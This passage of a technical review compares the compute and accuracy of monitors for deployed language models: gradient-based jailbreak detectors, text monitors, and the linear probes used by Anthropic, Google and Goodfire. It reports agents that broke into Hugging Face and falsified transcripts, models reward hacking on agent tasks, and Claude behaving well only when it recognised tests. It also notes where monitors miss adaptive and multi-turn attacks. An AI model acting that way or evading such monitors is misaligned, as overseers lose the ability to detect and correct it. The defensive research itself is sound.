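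*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) computes gradients for both "Sure" and "Sorry" and flags a prompt only if both resemble those of the unsafe examples. If it flags a prompt, it forces the answer to begin with a refusal. Compared with GradSafe, it reduced false alarms on XSTest from 7.1% to 3.3%, but it also caught fewer unsafe prompts, 91% instead of 95%. On ToxicChat, false alarms rose from 1.6% to 2.5% and the share of unsafe prompts caught rose from 66% to 73%.

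Two other recent methods predict whether a model's answer will be wrong. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) compares a question's gradients with average gradients from questions the model got right or wrong. It was tested on eleven models with up to 12 billion parameters and told correct from incorrect answers 71–78% of the time. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the model knows enough to answer by comparing the number of independent directions in its gradients with the number in its internal states.

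The table shows the published overheads.

| Detector | Model | Time without the check | Time with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Vicuna 7B | 0.41 s per query | 4.59 s |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Llama 2 7B | 86.6 ms to first token | 99.9 ms |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Mixtral 8x7B | 101.3 ms to first token | 119.1 ms |
| Grad Detect, all layers | Qwen2.5 3B | 45 ms per forward pass | 92 ms |
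| Grad Detect, last five layers | Qwen2.5 3B | 45 ms per forward pass | 68 ms |
| GRADE | Llama 8B | About 2.9 s | 0.063 s more |

The times reported in Grad Detect fit the operation count best, with the backward pass taking about as long as the forward pass. Using only the last five of the model's 36 layers halved the added time. A cut in proportion to the layers removed would have been about six sevenths, but some of the work probably doesn't depend on the number of layers. Kamat and colleagues found that those five layers held over 97% of the useful signal.

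GRADE's overhead is 2.2%, which implies a time of 2.9 seconds. That is far too long for processing a short question, so it probably includes generating an answer. The same backward pass can therefore add about 100% to prompt processing and about 2% to a whole request.

The overheads for Gradient-Controlled Decoding, 15% and 17%, are lower than expected for a method that computes two sets of weight gradients. Chiniya and colleagues don't break down the time, so these figures need an independent test more than any others in the table. Their Mixtral result does show that a gradient detector can run on a mixture-of-experts model.

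### Accuracy on real conversations

In September 2026, Sheta and Masoudi tested GradSafe on 537 jailbreaks that people had written over several turns, and accuracy was a bigger problem than compute. The detector scored each user turn together with up to two earlier ones, using one backward pass per turn, and kept the highest score.

The results depended heavily on which harmless conversations the attacks were compared with. GradSafe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.98 when another AI model had written the harmless conversations, but 0.76 when they were real chat logs from the WildChat collection. (AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation.) A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the AI-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

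Scoring each turn alone worked better, with an AUC of 0.81, and takes less compute because the software processes each turn only once. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless conversations, this version caught 51% of attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would catch about 500 attacks in a million conversations and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

GradSafe did no better than chance on Crescendo, an automated attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer through innocent-looking questions. On Qwen2.5 7B, GradSafe's AUC for the human-written attacks was between 0.55 and 0.59. A detector that works on one model may therefore need new thresholds on another, or not work there at all.

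Llama Guard did even worse than GradSafe on the human-written attacks, with an AUC of about 0.45. But the test gave it only the user's turns, and it is designed to read the model's replies as well, so the result doesn't show that using gradients is better than reading the whole conversation.

### Larger models and occasional gradients

Path methods such as integrated gradients are arguably out of reach for models with a trillion parameters. At 16-bit precision, the weights take up 2 TB. If the model is dense, 50 steps on a 1,000-token prompt take 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 16 seconds on 32 GPUs at the usual rate. A 10,000-token prompt takes nearly three minutes.

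The compute a path method needs relative to ordinary use doesn't grow with the model, though it does for a full Jacobian. Fifty steps take about as much compute as 100 forward passes whether the model has 7 billion parameters or a trillion, so running them on every request is impractical at either size. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters may use only 50 billion for each token, so each pass can take less compute than on Llama 3.1 70B. Some substitutes for path methods also need less compute. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT, which needs a single backward pass, converges to integrated gradients when the changes to the input are small.

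Computing gradients occasionally is practical for a model of any size, and a developer can choose where to use them in several ways. The simplest is random sampling. If a model misbehaves in 1,000 conversations, a 1% sample will contain about ten of them, but it has only a 1% chance of including a single disastrous action.

Escalation computes gradients only on transcripts flagged by a first check that uses less compute. If that check flags 1% of traffic, computing one gradient on each flagged transcript adds 2% to compute. But attacks missed by the first check never reach the gradient step. If the first check catches 70% of attacks and the gradient step confirms 80% of those, the two steps together catch 56%.

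Checking prompts in stages saves compute only if the first stage clears most of them. Gradient Cuff's first stage takes 0.97 seconds on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.42 seconds for an unprotected answer, and the detector stops there if it rejects the prompt. But harmless prompts nearly always go on to the second stage, so the detector would run all 110 queries for most users.

A developer can also compute gradients on a smaller model. Reading a transcript with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 11% of the compute of reading it with Llama 3.1 70B. Computing one gradient on every transcript with the smaller model would add 23%, and doing so on a tenth of them would add 2.3%. The saving disappears for some mixture-of-experts models, because one that uses 5.7 billion parameters per token needs fewer operations than the 8-billion-parameter model.

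A smaller stand-in model is suitable for judging whether a prompt looks harmful, because that depends on the prompt's text. Its gradients don't show why the larger model gave a particular answer, because they are computed from the stand-in alone.

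## What monitors of deployed models compute

GradSafe and the other gradient detectors are research systems. The monitors that AI companies describe running on their own products need only forward passes. They either send the text to another language model or apply a small classifier to internal states that the deployed model has already computed.

### Models that read text

The most common way to monitor an AI agent is with a second language model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that this model reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), or both. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically a frontier agent too.

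A monitor's compute depends on its size. Using a second copy of Llama 3.1 70B to read everything the first one reads and writes doubles the operation count, or more than doubles it if the monitor writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

OpenAI uses a monitor of this kind. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on those agents at the time.

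Text monitors depend on the relevant information appearing in what the model writes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. In its tests of frontier models, several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues expected. This gives developers a reason to monitor internal states as well.

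### The compute for a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in a residual-stream vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. On Llama 3.1 70B, probing one layer takes 8,192 multiplications per token and about as many additions. A probe that reads all L layers of width d takes 2Ld operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) uses this formula to show that probes add almost nothing to compute. For Llama, the total is 1.3 million operations per token, about a hundred-thousandth of a forward pass.

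The table compares monitors for each token of a fairly short text.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of a Llama forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 16,384 | 0.00001% |
| Linear probe, all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.001% |
| Small neural-network probe, one layer | 1.7 million | 0.001% |
| Jacobian lens, 100 words, all 80 layers | 131 million | 0.1% |
| Text monitor with 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 11% |
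| Text monitor as large as Llama | 140 billion | 100% |
| One gradient on a reread transcript | 280 billion | 200% |

A probe also needs very little memory. The server can add each layer's contribution to a running total as soon as it computes that layer, then discard the layer's activations as usual. The weights of an 80-layer linear probe take up 1.3 MB.

This saving applies only while the model is running. If a developer trains a new probe in December and wants to apply it to conversations from November, the model has to process those conversations again unless the developer stored its internal states the first time. Storing Llama's residual stream takes 1.3 MB per token.

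Training a probe uses gradients only with respect to the probe's own weights. The model runs forward once on each training example and needs no backward pass.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 version added 23% to compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic. It checked prompts with one language model and answers with another, so attackers could sometimes succeed by splitting up or disguising a request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. Testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it, but it used 50% more compute.

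Checking most exchanges with only a small model or a probe then reduced the compute. One version screened all traffic with a small language model and sent about 10% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final version replaced the small model with a linear probe on every layer of the model it protects.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
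|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reported compute figures are roughly consistent. The Haiku 4.5 classifier takes about a third as much compute as the earlier single classifier, which puts the Haiku 4.5 classifier at about 50 on this scale. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 50 is about 2.8, close to the reported 3.5. If the baseline of 100 corresponds to the 2025 system's overhead of 23%, the final system adds about 0.8% to the compute of serving the model.

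The evidence that the probe version is also more robust than the two-model version is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the two-model version's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Still, replacing the small language model with a probe didn't cause an obvious loss of protection.

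The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues used a loss that gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger a refusal. In use, a moving average smooths the scores instead and needs only one stored number per conversation.

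On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than the small language model and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It did worse when it used fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is one reason to have a second check. Combining its score with Haiku's worked better than either score alone, because the two made different mistakes.

The traffic figures come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without changing the answers. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system guards Sonnet 4.5, but they give no figures from a period when it could block answers.

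Replacing Haiku with a gradient computation in this design would take a lot of compute. By the f(1 + k) rule, rereading the escalated 5.5% of traffic with one gradient each would add 11% to compute. Computing gradients only for the 0.05% of traffic that the system refuses would add 0.1% and could help staff investigate those cases.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not its answers.

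Their chosen probe reads one layer, halfway through the model. It passes each token's vector through a small network with two layers of 100 units, and ten attention heads then score the result. The probe takes an attention-weighted average of the scores within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. At Llama's width this would take about 1.7 million operations per token, nearly all of them in the small network's first layer. That is about as much compute as running a linear probe at all 80 layers.

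Taking the highest window matters for long prompts. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 1,000-token harmful request. If the harmful tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the average over the whole prompt is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, while the highest ten-token window scores 5.

The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the same requests. In the overall error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

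| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 2.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Chosen probe, trained on short prompts | 2.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 3.5% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 6.2% | 99.1% | 0.5% |

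Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute because the software has to keep moving states between the computer's main memory and the chips. At Llama's width, the states from a single layer take up 16 GB for a prompt of a million tokens. Designing a better probe avoided this. Kramár and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, try about 2,500 designs. The best did about as well as the one they had designed by hand.

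The probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a Flash classifier. As at Anthropic, the best results came from combining the two, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the compute, although the error bars were wide. Every classifier still missed some known jailbreaks, and Kramár and colleagues don't think their methods do much to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

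"Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini" reports that the work it describes informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. It is the clearest public statement that a frontier developer reads a model's internal states in production. The paper doesn't disclose which probe design Google deployed, what share of traffic the probes cover or what happens when a probe flags a prompt.

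### Goodfire's monitors

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by cheating. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks. The models cheated in 50–96% of runs, for example by recalling a solution from memory instead of working it out, or by reasoning about what hidden tests would check.

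Goodfire found an internal signal for cheating without computing gradients. It took the models' average internal state on simple code examples of cheating and subtracted the average on honest examples. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the resulting direction would be (2, 0). Finding the direction takes one forward pass per example, and measuring a token's internal state along it takes one dot product.

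To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. These included a passage about computer makers who design their machines to do well on speed tests. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cheating that monitors reading the chain of thought missed, and that the probes worked on tasks unlike the training examples.

Goodfire says the probes can monitor for reward hacking in real time, and calls using a second language model as the judge "slow and prohibitively expensive". A linear probe at one layer uses about a millionth as many operations as an 8-billion-parameter text monitor. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its accuracy results need an independent check.

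### Audits and incident investigations

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

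Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy "white-box" monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activations. The term covers probes and lenses as well as gradients, and he doesn't say that Anthropic runs a backward pass on live traffic. He says his team has put significant effort into investigating incidents, including ones where Claude models attacked real systems during tests. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

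Anthropic has given more detail about its audits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, presents auditing as an application of the Jacobian lens. Computing the lens requires gradients, but using it in an audit requires only forward passes. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release used a different tool for reading internal states, natural language autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. The tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

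This kind of reading takes much more compute than a probe, even without a backward pass. If the describing model is the size of Llama and writes 100 tokens about one state, it uses as much compute as Llama uses to process 100 tokens. Describing the state at every token would therefore multiply the compute for serving the model by about 100. An auditor can choose a few important tokens to describe, but a live monitor would need something else to choose them.

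Not every investigation has used internal states. Henry searched OpenAI's and METR's reports on the Hugging Face incident and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. Investigators at METR, an independent evaluator, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, parts of which some agents had falsified. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Without access to the model, nobody could have computed a gradient afterwards.

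Investigators also have to choose which transcripts to examine when there are too many to reread. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, rereading them all with Llama 3.1 70B would take about 94,000 GPU-hours, and computing one gradient for each would take another 94,000. Probe scores saved while the model was running would narrow the search with almost no extra compute.

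None of these companies reports running a gradient-based method on live traffic, but the public record is limited. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published designs for some misuse monitors, but neither has published a full list of what it runs. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI screens for biological topics with a fast classifier before a more thorough check, but it isn't public whether any OpenAI monitor reads internal states. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how often its incident investigators compute gradients, or for which questions.

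### Directions found by gradients

A monitor can combine the two approaches by using directions in the model's internal states that were found offline with gradients, and reading them during ordinary forward passes. The Jacobian lens already works like this. Its score for one word at one layer is a dot product with a fixed vector, just like a linear probe's score. The only difference is that the lens gets the vector's 8,192 weights from derivatives of the model's output, while a probe gets them from labelled examples.

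Finding lens directions and training probes both take little compute. On Llama, finding one word's lens directions from 1,000 short prompts takes under two GPU-minutes. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples, and running Llama on that many 1,000-token prompts takes about 20 GPU-minutes. A developer therefore has no strong computational reason to prefer either method.

The argument for gradient-based methods is that they don't need labels. An auditor can read a lens's output without deciding in advance what to look for, and may notice a word such as "fake" where nothing in the text suggests it. Labelled examples are much harder to collect for behaviour that is rare or that nobody has seen yet.

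Labels are useful for training a monitor because they describe the behaviour it is supposed to detect. A lens direction for "hack" measures how much a state disposes the model to say "hack", which may be just as strong when the model is helping someone secure a server. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of hacking and of security work can learn to separate them. Training could also choose the lens direction if that worked best, so a well-fitted probe should do at least as well on the training examples as any direction found by gradients. The lens direction could still do better on unfamiliar kinds of text, where probes often lose accuracy.

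There is no good evidence yet that gradients produce better monitors than probes trained on labelled examples, because none of the studies described here compares such probes with directions found by gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey compared the J++ lens with two earlier lenses, and Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and tuned lens. The studies by Cunningham and colleagues and by Kramár and colleagues compared trained probes only with each other and with language models.

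The closest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which split an internal state into learned features much as transcoders do for MLPs. Researchers hoped that a probe built on these features would stay more accurate on unfamiliar text, because each feature was supposed to represent a real concept. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that this mostly turned out to be false. The result is about learned features, not gradients, but it is a reason not to assume that a more interpretable direction makes a more reliable monitor.

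That experience is partly why the team changed its approach. It had been trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, but was disappointed with the progress and found that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and agents. It now recommends choosing a measurable task, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and developing more complex ones only if those fail.

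Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's internal states, misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from the difference between a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it. The experiment tested methods for changing behaviour, so a different method might still be best for detection.

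The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things researchers didn't know to look for, but recommends building a dataset once there is a clear target. Gradient methods could be used in the same way. An investigator might use a lens or an attribution graph to find out what happened in one incident, then collect examples of that behaviour and train a probe to detect it. To test whether the gradient-derived direction would work as well as the probe, a researcher could run both at the same layer, set them to the same false-alarm rate, and count the cases each misses on text unlike the training examples.
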